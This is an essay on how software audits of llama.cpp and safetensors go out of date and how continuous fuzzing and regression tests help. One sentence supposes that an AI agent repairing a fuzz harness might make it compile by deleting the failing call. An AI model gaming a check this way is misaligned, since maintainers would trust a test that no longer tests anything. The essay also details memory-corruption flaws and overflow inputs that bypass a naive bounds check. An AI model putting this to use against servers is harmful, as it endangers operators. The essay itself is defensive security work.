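### The ten flaws from DEF CON

The best evidence that new code can make an audit out of date is one of Cyera's ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities, which became public around the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. On 21 December 2025, llama.cpp's developers added an option that unloads an idle model from memory. With this option on, the server could free a model that a request was still using, as described earlier. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026), the flaw starts with b7492, the build that introduced the option, and it affects only servers with the option on. Auditors who finished on 20 December could not have found it.

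The dates for other flaws in the group are less certain. Two of them affect the code that restores a saved conversation state from disk. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43629* gives the affected builds for one as b4882 to b9058. For the other, two records of the same CVE entry disagree:

| Record | Affected builds | Length of the range |
|---|---|---|
| OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* | b4882 to b8486 | 3,605 |
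| VulnCheck's *llama cpp b5702 b7653 out of bounds read information disclosure* | b5702 to b7653 | 1,952 |

VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number, may have revised its entry, in which case one of these is an older copy. Either way, the first affected build in a CVE record is only a clue to when a mistake entered the code. The evidence for the idle option is much stronger because Cyera also identifies the commit and the feature.

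Cyera reported a third flaw, an overflow in a function that prepares batches of tokens, on 13 July 2025. The developers closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026, and the flaw was still in the code on 1 June, 323 days after the report. An old audit that listed this flaw would still have been right about it. Five of the ten flaws had no patch on 1 June, and Cyera published its own patches for them.

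Cyera does not explain why the developers closed its reports. The program that calls llama.cpp supplies the number that overflows in the batch function, and an attacker needs write access to the server's storage directory to exploit the restored state. Maintainers who define vulnerabilities narrowly could regard both as misuse by the operator. The flaws in the idle option are harder to dismiss because ordinary network requests can reach them.

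### The RPC server

The first three recorded flaws in the RPC server date from August 2024, and build b3561 fixed them all. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024) describes an unchecked element type. The other two arose because the server used the data address in a tensor description without checking it. This let a client read from an address of its choice (OSV's *CVE-2024-42478*, 2024) or write to one (INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479*, 2024).

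Later entries concern the same descriptions:

| CVE entry | Cause | Repair | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34159 | No bounds checks if the buffer handle was 0 | b8492 | Unknown |
| CVE-2026-78147 | No checks on the operation or its settings | None recorded | Left by a narrow repair |
| CVE-2026-78148 | A graph could make the server use an empty pointer | Proposed | Unknown |
| CVE-2026-86317 | Certain tensor sizes triggered an assertion | None recorded | Unknown |
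| CVE-2026-137567 | No bounds check if a tensor had no elements | b12658 | New in b11450 |

NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes the flaw with handle 0 as another way to read and write arbitrary memory. It is unclear from the record whether the 2024 repair missed this case or a later change reopened it.

The next entry is a partial repair only in a loose sense. Debian quotes a description that faults the repair for handle 0 because it rejected one empty pointer but did not check the operation or its settings. That repair was meant to add a missing check on the buffer, and it did so, though not perfectly at first. An auditor who reviewed only the repair could have marked it as resolved and still approved a server that accepted two other fields without checking them.

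Three of the entries, CVE-2026-86317, CVE-2026-78147 and CVE-2026-78148, probably came from one search. Their public issues are numbered 25288, 25289 and 25299, so people filed them at almost the same time. The issue with the lowest number received the highest CVE number. Counting CVE entries by date would make these look like a steady stream of new discoveries and suggest a continuing decline in security, even though all three may have come from a single afternoon's work.

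The reports had different outcomes. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) mentions a proposed fix that awaits acceptance. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* records that the project's issue tracker automatically closed the report about the assertion after a period without responses. The report about unchecked operations was closed in the same way. An automatic closure does not mean that a developer judged the report wrong.

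CVE-2026-137567 is the strongest sign of newly introduced flaws in this component. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), it affects builds from b11450 until the fix in b12658. Based on the recent pace of builds, b11450 dates from about 19 September 2026. If the recorded range is right, an audit in August would have been too early to find the flaw.

The server skipped its bounds check when the destination of a copy was a tensor with no elements. Skipping the check is safe only if nothing is copied, but the client also sends the source tensor, which may have elements. The destination address was wrong, so the copy could write outside the buffer. The fix has to check the address whatever the size of the destination. In 2023, the safetensors auditors had noted tensors of size zero as a harmless oddity, which they apparently were in safetensors.

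Faisal, citing an unnamed analysis, calls this the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks. He also mentions a flaw in llama-server's grammar code that lets a client hang the server and exhaust its memory. That flaw lasted about a year, from b7118 until b12604. OSS-Fuzz was fuzzing grammar parsing for part of that time, but its fuzzer covered very little of the code.

An audit can be invalidated by new code (the idle option and the zero-element tensor) or by an incomplete fix (CVE-2026-27940). These cases cannot show how often audits go out of date, because researchers choose where to look. llama.cpp received far more attention in 2026 than in 2024, so the number of reports would probably have risen even if the code had stayed the same.

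### Copies of the code

An audit of one project also leaves out the copies and reimplementations that people run. llama.cpp's repository used to include a sample Android app, and Cyera reports that dozens of other projects copied it. The sample let one thread free the model's working memory while another was using it. The developers replaced the sample on 17 December 2025 for other reasons. Anyone who audits llama.cpp today will not find the old file, but an app with a copy from 2024 still has the flaw. The replacement is only partly safe, because its C++ code has no lock and relies on the Kotlin code above it to make one call at a time.

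Even two readers in the same repository can apply different checks. According to Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), llama.cpp's Python reader in May 2026 lacked the C++ reader's limit of four dimensions per tensor, so a file could make the Python reader request an enormous amount of memory. Similarly, when Trail of Bits audited safetensors, the official library rejected duplicate keys, but an independent Python parser accepted them, and the audit's good result did not extend to that parser.

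Debian's packages are weaker evidence for the fifth premise than they first appear. Debian lists version 0.4.0 of llama.cpp in its development branch and 0.2.0 in the branch for its next release, and marks both as vulnerable to the assertion flaw. But the delay in fixing it began with llama.cpp's developers, who had not released a repair that Debian could have included.

A delay can also protect users, because an old copy keeps its known flaws but lacks those that developers have introduced since. For example, an earlier Debian package has the version number 10271. If that corresponds to build b10271, the package predates the flaw with zero-element tensors.

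### When an audit keeps its value

An audit goes out of date slowly if the software hardly changes, which is nearly the case for safetensors. EleutherAI noted in its announcement that the format and the library had undergone very few modifications since their creation. The second, third and fourth premises barely apply to such a project.

Writing the safetensors library in Rust also limits the damage a flaw can do. The auditors found no "unsafe" code in it, meaning code that switches off the compiler's memory checks. Both safetensors and GGUF had size calculations that could overflow. In safetensors, a program that used the resulting tensor would stop with an error, while in llama.cpp, which is written in C++, the program could overwrite other data in memory. A flaw introduced into the Rust library after an audit is therefore likely to do less damage, although a crash can still take down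 a service.

An audit of a stable format need not expire after a fixed time, but the format can depend on software that changes. Safetensors uses a separate JSON library to read its header, and Dahlgren and colleagues warn that a change in how that library treats duplicate keys would change which files safetensors accepts. They cite another JSON library, UltraJSON, which has treated some text characters inconsistently over its history. Hugging Face has since recorded the exact versions of the Rust packages it builds with, which reduces this risk until somebody updates them.

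Auditors also find faults that a fuzzer would miss. At most four of the ten safetensors findings describe a possible crash, and the auditors could not construct an input that triggered one of those four. The rest include duplicate keys, the conversion tool's use of pickle and the lack of tests for bad files. The auditors found these by asking what the format should guarantee, and a fuzzer that watches for crashes could not have reported them.

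Findings about a format's design also last longer than findings about particular lines of code. To show that a safetensors file could carry extra data, the auditors built polyglots that combined it with PDF, ZIP and two other formats. Their report was itself a valid ZIP archive containing these examples. Hugging Face fixed the problem in safetensors within weeks. The 2023 finding also applied to GGUF, but GGUF loaders still accepted extra data in November 2026, when Düzgün found malware after the last tensor in GGUF files from two repositories.

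The same attack shows that checks on individual models can go out of date too. Düzgün reports that the attacker first uploaded models with the hidden program and only later made their chat templates malicious. A scanner that checked only the template on the first day would have approved it, because it was still harmless.

The third objection is that AI systems may make audits so cheap that projects can repeat them constantly. Some evidence supports this. On 15 May 2026, Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, audited llama.cpp's two GGUF readers and reported six flaws. It rated one critical, two high and three medium. The advisory gives the same date for discovery and publication. The safetensors auditors took five days to do their audit and several more weeks to produce their final report.

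The quality of the six reports is uneven. The missing limit in the Python reader is plausible and easy to check, because the C++ reader already has that limit. The supposedly critical flaw is much less convincing. It concerns the alignment setting, which has no upper limit, so a large value can send the reader past the end of the file. A limit would be sensible, but Openwall's advisory makes two mistakes in arguing for the severity:

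- For 64-bit computers, it calculates with a 32-bit alignment, although the code it quotes appears to store a 64-bit number.
- Its test file gives the 17-character key `general.alignment` a length of 16. The reader would take the last letter as part of the next field and reject the file before using the alignment.

Two of the medium findings are also doubtful, because existing checks described in the advisory cover at least part of each problem. No maintainer confirms any of the six in the advisory. The audit shows that a fast audit can be unreliable, but it is only one audit by one agent. Newer systems may do better, so it is weak evidence of how accurate AI audits can become.

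Even if audits were cheap enough to repeat after every important change, the need to repeat them would show that a single audit isn't enough. Repeated audits would catch flaws like the one in the idle option earlier, perhaps before release.

However, they would not repair anything. Someone still has to check each report, write a fix, and make sure the fix covers neighbouring code and reaches the copies. Publishing findings on the day of discovery, as in May 2026, gives developers no time to do this before attackers can read them. llama.cpp's developers were already leaving some reports unanswered, since their issue tracker closed two of the RPC reports for inactivity, including one about a server that did not check which operation a stranger had asked it to run.

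## Continuous fuzzing and regression tests

Continuous fuzzing runs a project's fuzzers repeatedly as developers change the code. Few projects can afford an audit after every change, but repeating automated fuzzing costs little. It works best alongside regression tests, which replay inputs from old failures to check that the bugs have not returned. Projects usually run both through continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests each proposed change.

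### From a code change to a release

For a project such as llama.cpp, a complete routine might look like this:

1. For every proposed change, the CI system replays the saved inputs: crashes from old bugs, and small valid files that must still load. A failure blocks the change.
2. It then fuzzes the changed code for about ten minutes.
3. Every night, the fuzzers run for hours on the latest version, starting from the corpus of the night before.
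4. For each failure, a program shortens the input for as long as the failure persists. It then groups failures that seem to have the same cause.
5. A developer receives one report per group, with the shortest input and the range of changes in which the failure first appeared.
6. The developer repairs the bug and adds the input to the regression tests in the same change.
7. Before a release, the project replays the whole corpus with every sanitizer and on every supported device.

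Google offers tools for most of these steps.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Builds enrolled open-source projects daily and fuzzes them on Google's computers, free of charge |
| ClusterFuzz | Runs the fuzzers behind OSS-Fuzz, groups crashes, files reports and checks repairs |
| CIFuzz | Fuzzes proposed changes to OSS-Fuzz projects hosted on GitHub |
| ClusterFuzzLite | Runs short and nightly fuzzing in a project's own CI system |

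Google's ClusterFuzz system automatically files bug reports for the crashes it can reproduce (Google, *ClusterFuzz*). It then replays each saved crash once a day until the crash stops, and records which changes contain the fix (Google, *Fixing a bug*).

To avoid attributing old bugs to a new change, CIFuzz reports a crash only if it can reproduce the crash on the new code and older builds do not crash on the same input, according to Google's *Continuous Integration*. By default it fuzzes for ten minutes. If it has coverage data, it runs only the fuzzers that the change affects. Otherwise it divides the time among all of them, which would give llama.cpp's six fuzzers 100 seconds each. Selecting fuzzers by coverage requires good coverage, since a fuzzer meant to test the GGUF parser may not run when the parser changes if it has never reached that code.

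CIFuzz also starts from a public copy of the corpus that is 30 days old. This copy has no files that use a field developers added last week, so a project should keep its newest seeds next to its code.

ClusterFuzzLite's short mode stops at the first crash, even if other fuzzers have not yet run. A developer who fixes that crash therefore has to run the test again. Google's *Running ClusterFuzzLite* recommends combining this mode with a longer daily run, which continues after a crash and builds up the corpus for the short runs.

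### How much repeated fuzzing finds

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The first session found a bug in almost 36% of projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the rate had fallen to 4.9%, and after that its median was 2.19%. Most projects run one session a day, so a rate of 2.19% means about eight sessions a year that find a bug:

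365 × 0.0219 = 8.0

Many of the bugs found early were already in the code when the project joined OSS-Fuzz. The later rate of bug discovery is a better argument for continuous fuzzing, because it hardly declines over thousands of sessions.

The researchers also compared each session's coverage with that of the session before.

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that did not |
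|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Bugs were more common when coverage rose or fell. Shirai and colleagues suggest that coverage often falls because developers have added a lot of code that the fuzzer does not yet reach. They recommend fuzzing for longer after large changes, which is sensible for model loaders that gain support for a new architecture every few weeks.

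Harnesses can also become outdated, though most hold up surprisingly well. Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025) tracked 342 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz for *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*. They found that average coverage declined only slightly over several years, but about 5% of fuzz targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. cURL, a widely used download tool, lost much of its fuzzing coverage, and its developers learned of this only from a security review in 2024.

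### Which machine-learning projects do this

llama.cpp was in OSS-Fuzz in April 2026, as Fuzz Introspector's coverage reports show, although its fuzzers barely tested the model loader. The evidence for PyTorch and TensorFlow is older. When Yegorov and colleagues examined them for their 2024 paper, TensorFlow had only simple fuzzers in OSS-Fuzz, for tasks such as decoding Base64 text, and PyTorch had none. TensorFlow's more useful fuzzers, for image and audio files, were missing because of compilation problems. The researchers got them to compile and found an endless loop in the code that reads WAV audio files.

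They then built their own pipeline in GitLab CI to fuzz these libraries through Python. An external event, such as a code change, starts it. The pipeline builds the project with AddressSanitizer, fuzzes each target on up to four processor cores, removes redundant inputs from the corpus, measures coverage and groups the crashes. In the experiments, fuzzing stopped after an hour without new coverage, or after 24 hours.

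| Target | Crashing inputs | Distinct bugs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.13, loading a saved model | 345 | 2 | Invalid memory reads in FlatBuffers, a data-format library |
| h5py 3.8.0, opening an HDF5 file | 190 | 1 | A read outside a buffer in the HDF5 library |
| TensorFlow 2.11, several file and text functions | 0 | 0 | |

All three bugs were in libraries that the Python packages depend on, so auditors who read only PyTorch's own code would have missed the first two. The researchers proposed fixes for all three. Sorting the crashes was almost entirely automatic. Replaying PyTorch's 345 inputs took 63 minutes, mostly because Python was slow to start each time. Grouping them took about three seconds.

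*CEDAR*, by Xie, Wang and colleagues, describes a system for nightly tests of individual library functions. The system combines DocTer, which generates inputs from documentation, with EAGLE, which compares calculations that should agree. In tests of ten versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow, it found 83 bugs, 23 of them new. Of the 83, 15 were in new code and 68 in existing code.

One TensorFlow function crashed on large values until version 2.4.0 fixed the bug, but from version 2.7.0 the same input crashed it again. A regression test with that input would have caught the bug before release. Fuzzing old code repeatedly is also useful because random inputs can miss a bug in any single run. CEDAR found another bug in only two of ten runs for this reason. At that rate, ten nightly runs would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding it.

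Xie and colleagues estimate that continuous testing could have revealed the 23 new bugs an average of 338.6 days earlier. This retrospective estimate assumes that someone ran CEDAR on each release day and found the bug at once. A full run took about eight and a half hours per library on a 56-core server, so one such server could test both libraries every day.

CEDAR took its input rules from old documentation because nightly versions had none. This worked because 96% of parameter descriptions stayed the same from one version to the next. Reusing old rules is riskier for file formats, since one new mandatory field can make every old file invalid.

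### Keeping up with a changing format

Suppose llama.cpp's loader began to require a new metadata entry. It would reject every old seed at that check. The fuzzers would keep running and report no bugs, but they would test almost nothing. A project can guard against this by labelling every file in its corpus:

```
file:       qwen3-q8_0.gguf
format:     GGUF version 3
writer:     build b12658
contains:   qwen3 architecture, Q8_0 weights
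expected:   accept
```

With these labels, the nightly run can try files and loaders from different periods together.

| File | Loader | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Current | The same tensors as before, or a clear error if support has ended |
| New | Old | The correct tensors, or a clear error |
| New | Current | The correct tensors |

A file's expected result can change over time. llama.cpp's loader no longer accepts GGUF version 1, so version 1 files should stay in the corpus with the label "reject". Opening new files with old loaders needs particular care, because developers cannot change loaders that people have already installed. If an old loader silently builds the wrong model from a new file, developers should raise the format's version number so that old loaders reject such files.

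The project should also regenerate its valid seeds every night with the current file writer and keep the old ones. It should store labelled files apart from the fuzzer's own corpus, because ClusterFuzzLite's daily pruning deletes files that add no code coverage and could delete the only file with a particular quantized type.

A useful rule is that every new field or architecture must come with a generator for valid files and a harness that reads them. The CI system can enforce part of this:

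```python
for name in architectures_in_source():
    seeds = corpus.find(architecture=name, format=CURRENT_VERSION)
    assert any(model_loads(s) for s in seeds), name
```

If a developer adds an architecture without a working seed, this test fails. The test has to load each seed as a complete model, because otherwise a file with a misspelt tensor name would pass the test but keep the fuzzer from getting past an early check.

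Coverage alerts catch problems that this rule misses. The figures here are invented:

| Situation | Lines covered | Total lines | Coverage | Seeds accepted | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 98% | |
| A | 6,000 | 12,000 | 50% | 98% | New code without suitable seeds or a harness |
| B | 1,500 | 10,100 | 15% | 4% | A format change made the seeds invalid |
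| C | 1,500 | 8,000 | 19% | 98% | The build left out a fuzzer or a feature |

The percentage alone would not distinguish B from C, which need different repairs. Situation A is common in growing projects. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, the fuzzers ran almost the same number of lines for years while the code grew, so the percentage fell steadily.

Görz and colleagues found similar causes when they examined real losses of coverage by hand, and they worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add warnings to Fuzz Introspector. But an alert triggered only by falling coverage would have missed the problem with llama.cpp's model-loading fuzzer, which covered very little code from the first available report onward. A project therefore also needs a minimum requirement, such as a rule that at least one seed must load completely.

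### Why one saved crash is a weak test

Replaying a saved crashing input tests only that input. Closely related inputs can still fail if the fix was partial, as was the first fix for the total-size overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF parser.

An invented loader shows how this happens. It reads the 160-byte GGUF file described earlier, in which a text of 5 bytes starts at byte 64. A fuzzer changes the stated length to 1,000, and the loader reads past the end of the file. The developer adds this check wherever the loader reads a block of data:

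```c
uint64_t end = start + count * width;     /* width = bytes per element */
if (end > file_size) return ERROR;
```

The saved crash now gives an end of 1,064, so the loader rejects it and the regression test passes. But the sum or the product can overflow, and three sibling cases still get through:

| Case | What the file states | Exact end | End in 64 bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved crash | Text at byte 64, 1,000 bytes | 1,064 | 1,064 | Rejected |
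| Longer text | Text at byte 64, 2^64 − 10 bytes | 2^64 + 54 | 54 | Accepted |
| Array | At byte 64, 2^61 + 1 numbers of 8 bytes | 2^64 + 72 | 72 | Accepted |
| Tensor | At byte 128 plus an offset of 2^64 − 64, 24 bytes | 2^64 + 88 | 88 | Accepted |

The tensor case is the hardest to notice. The tensor's start offset also wraps around, to byte 64, so the loader reads the weights from the middle of the metadata. The read stays within the file, so AddressSanitizer reports no error.

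To catch all four cases, the tester has to identify the rule that the crash broke and test that rule directly. Here, every block that a file describes must end inside the file. Python is convenient for this test because its whole numbers do not overflow:

```python
def check(file):
    if loader_accepts(file):
        for b in blocks(file):            # positions and sizes as the file states them
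            assert b.start + b.count * b.width <= len(file)
```

This is a property-based test, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs. The `blocks` function must not reuse the loader's arithmetic, or it could repeat the same mistake. The tester also needs valid files that must load, as in llama.cpp's own tests.

A better repair avoids the overflow by subtracting and dividing:

```c
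if (base > file_size || offset > file_size - base) return ERROR;
if (count > (file_size - base - offset) / width) return ERROR;
```

For the tensor, `base` is 128 and only 32 bytes of the file remain after it, so the huge offset fails the check on the first line. For the array, the second line allows at most (160 − 64) / 8 = 12 numbers. The four files then become regression tests and seeds for the fuzzer, which applies the same kinds of change to every other length, count and offset.

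The search should then extend to other functions that read sizes from the file, to readers in other languages and to copies in other projects. Xie and colleagues' results show that a similar bug can also be in the same operation. TensorFlow's transposed convolution crashed when a program requested an output with a negative size. Developers fixed this on 26 September 2022, but the next day's version still crashed if the requested size was very large. The first bug had hidden the second, which needed a separate fix.

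Language models can help the fuzzer reach the code around a repair. *SEEDSMITH* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a chosen function, such as one that developers have just patched. One model reads the source code to find a path to the function and the conditions for a crash there. Another writes Python scripts that create suitable seeds. In a test on 115 known bugs, fuzzers with these seeds triggered 16 that two ordinary setups never did. The test does not show how often this method finds new bugs related to the patched one, but patched functions seem a good place to try it.

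### Harnesses written and repaired by AI

Google began using language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz in 2023. SecurityWeek reported an early example in which model-written harnesses raised coverage of tinyxml2, a small XML library, from 38% to 69% without human help. In 2024, models drafted the harnesses and fixed compilation errors, but people still sorted the crashes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One of the 26 vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL, and Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) calls it one of the first that language models had discovered in critical software. Google lists 30 new bugs from OSS-Fuzz-Gen, the public version of this system.

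Generated harnesses often cause false alarms. *SAFuzz* (2026) criticises those from OSS-Fuzz-Gen as generic and prone to crashes caused by incorrect inputs. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the video library libaom, in which a generated harness chose between two image formats but always reserved memory for the smaller one. When it chose the larger format, libaom read past the end of the image and crashed deep inside the library, even though the mistake was in the harness.

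FuzzAgent tries to distinguish such mistakes from real bugs by inspecting the program's objects at the moment of the crash. If the harness is at fault, an AI agent corrects it. Other agents build the library, create seeds and work out which function calls would reach untested code.

On 20 C and C++ libraries, FuzzAgent covered 45.1% more branches than the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses and 191.2% more than OSS-Fuzz-Gen's. It reported 128 possible bugs, of which 102 (80%) were real and new, and developers have acknowledged or fixed 90. In the same study, only about one in 300 reports (0.32%) from PromeFuzz, an earlier system, was a real bug. FuzzAgent's language model cost an average of $3.17 per library, not counting the machines that ran the fuzzers. These results are strong, but they are for ordinary libraries. The nearest evidence for machine-learning functions is FlashFuzz, whose harnesses,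 written by a language model, worked for 73% of the PyTorch functions it tried.

Repairing old harnesses may save even more work than writing new ones. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds, 91,240 (9.4%) of which failed. An AI agent can fix many build errors, but it might make a harness compile by deleting the call that caused the error. Before accepting a repair, the CI system should check that the harness still loads the valid seeds, covers at least as much of the target code as before and finds a known bug in an old version. *FuzzPilot* describes a similar check for changes to a fuzzer's mutations. It tried 20 suggestions from a language model and accepted none, because none reached new code on a target that ordinary fuzzing had already exhausted.

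An old version used to test a fuzzer has to contain the known bug. Crucible's *Fuzzing llama.cpp* recommends build b3561 for reproducing CVE-2024-23496, one of the early overflows in the GGUF reader. The developers fixed that flaw in January 2024 and b3561 dates from August, so the build should already include the fix. If it does, failing to find the flaw there wouldn't indicate a problem with the fuzzer. A tester can first run the original crashing input on the old build to confirm that the bug is present.

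### Testing copies in other projects

Ollama includes its own modified copy of llama.cpp's tensor library, so its developers can introduce bugs that llama.cpp does not have. *Fuzzing Ollama*, another of Crucible's guides, recommends building the same harness against Ollama's copy and replaying each crash on both versions. The tester reports the bug to llama.cpp if both versions crash, or to Ollama if only Ollama's version does.

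If a crash occurs in both llama.cpp and Ollama, it would be better to report it to both projects, because a fix in llama.cpp does not protect Ollama's users until Ollama adopts it. A crash that occurs only in llama.cpp should also be investigated further, since Ollama may have fixed the bug, or its copy of llama.cpp may be too old to contain the affected code. Running llama.cpp's regression tests on Ollama's copy takes little effort and can reveal fixes that Ollama has not yet adopted.

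### Unreliable failures and too many reports

Some failures do not recur on every replay. If a timing bug appears in 10% of replays, one clean replay is very weak evidence that a repair worked. The unrepaired code would pass 29 replays in a row with a probability of 0.9^29, or 4.7%, so a tester needs about 29 clean replays to be 95% confident that the failure rate has fallen below 10%.

Numerical tests are also unreliable because a saved case whose error barely exceeds the tolerance may pass or fail after a harmless change in rounding. Testers should compare such results with a double-precision calculation and keep only cases with clear errors as regression tests. Borderline cases can go on a nightly list for someone to examine, but should not block a change.

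ClusterFuzz gives unreliable crashes low priority. It files a report only if the same crash occurs very often, and closes the report if the crash doesn't recur for two weeks. It drops unreported crashes after one week without a recurrence. A crash that occurs at random about once in 30 days has a 79% chance of not recurring within a week, so ClusterFuzz would usually drop it even though the bug was still there.

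llama.cpp's automatic closing of unanswered reports is harder to defend, because ClusterFuzz at least keeps running the code. A project that wants to close old reports automatically should first replay the saved input on the latest version and keep the report open if it still fails.

The underlying problem is a shortage of people. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that AI-generated reports and patches have overwhelmed many maintainers. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached patches from Google DeepMind's AI agent CodeMender to some reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. The system checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. A Google engineer also reviews each patch during the trial period. Projects can opt out, and Google withholds patches from those that restrict AI-written code.

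These checks are only as reliable as the project's tests. A patch that used the invented loader's overflowing check would compile and stop the saved input from causing a crash, but a property-based test in the project would show that the patch was incomplete.

### A weekly budget

Suppose a project has 1,000 machine-hours a week, six fuzzers and 18 changes a day, which is llama.cpp's recent rate of change. Suppose also that an hour on a machine with a GPU costs as much as ten hours on one without.

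| Job | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Replay saved inputs on every change | 126 changes × 5 minutes | 10.5 |
| Fuzz the changed code | 126 changes × 2 fuzzers × 10 minutes | 42 |
| Fuzz the latest version every night | 6 fuzzers × 12 hours × 7 | 504 |
| Try old and new files on old and new loaders | 4 hours × 7 | 28 |
| Measure coverage, prune the corpus, regenerate seeds | 3 hours × 7 | 21 |
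| Replay selected cases on a GPU | 2 hours × 7 × 10 | 140 |
| Fuzz two downstream copies | 2 × 24 hours | 48 |
| Shorten, group and replay crashes | | 50 |
| Reserve | | 156.5 |
| Total | | 1,000 |

The tests on each change take about 5% of the time, so cutting them would save little. GPU work takes 14%, although it lasts only two hours a night. The project should therefore search for unusual inputs on CPUs and use the GPU mainly to replay the most promising ones. It still has to run some searches on the GPU because some bugs exist only in GPU kernels.

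The reserve is enough for 13 extra 12-hour runs a week. New harnesses and large changes should get these first, because Shirai and colleagues found that bugs are most common in a project's early sessions and after coverage changes. The project could free more time by stopping a fuzzer after an hour without new coverage, as Yegorov and colleagues did. If three of the six fuzzers stopped after four hours each night, this would save 3 × 8 × 7 = 168 hours a week. But about a fifth of the sessions that found bugs in Shirai and colleagues' study had unchanged coverage, so every fuzzer should still get an occasional long run. A fuzzer that stops early every night may also be stuck at a fuzz blocker.

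Projects often run out of developer time before machine time. If checking a crash takes 20 minutes, which is within the range for FlashFuzz, a developer with four hours a week can check 12. If the fuzzers produce 40 groups of crashes a week, more fuzzing only lengthens the queue. The project should then move machine time from nightly fuzzing to grouping and replaying crashes, and fix the most frequent bugs first. Until developers fix a known bug, the fuzzers can avoid inputs that trigger it, as Reprise does for compilers.
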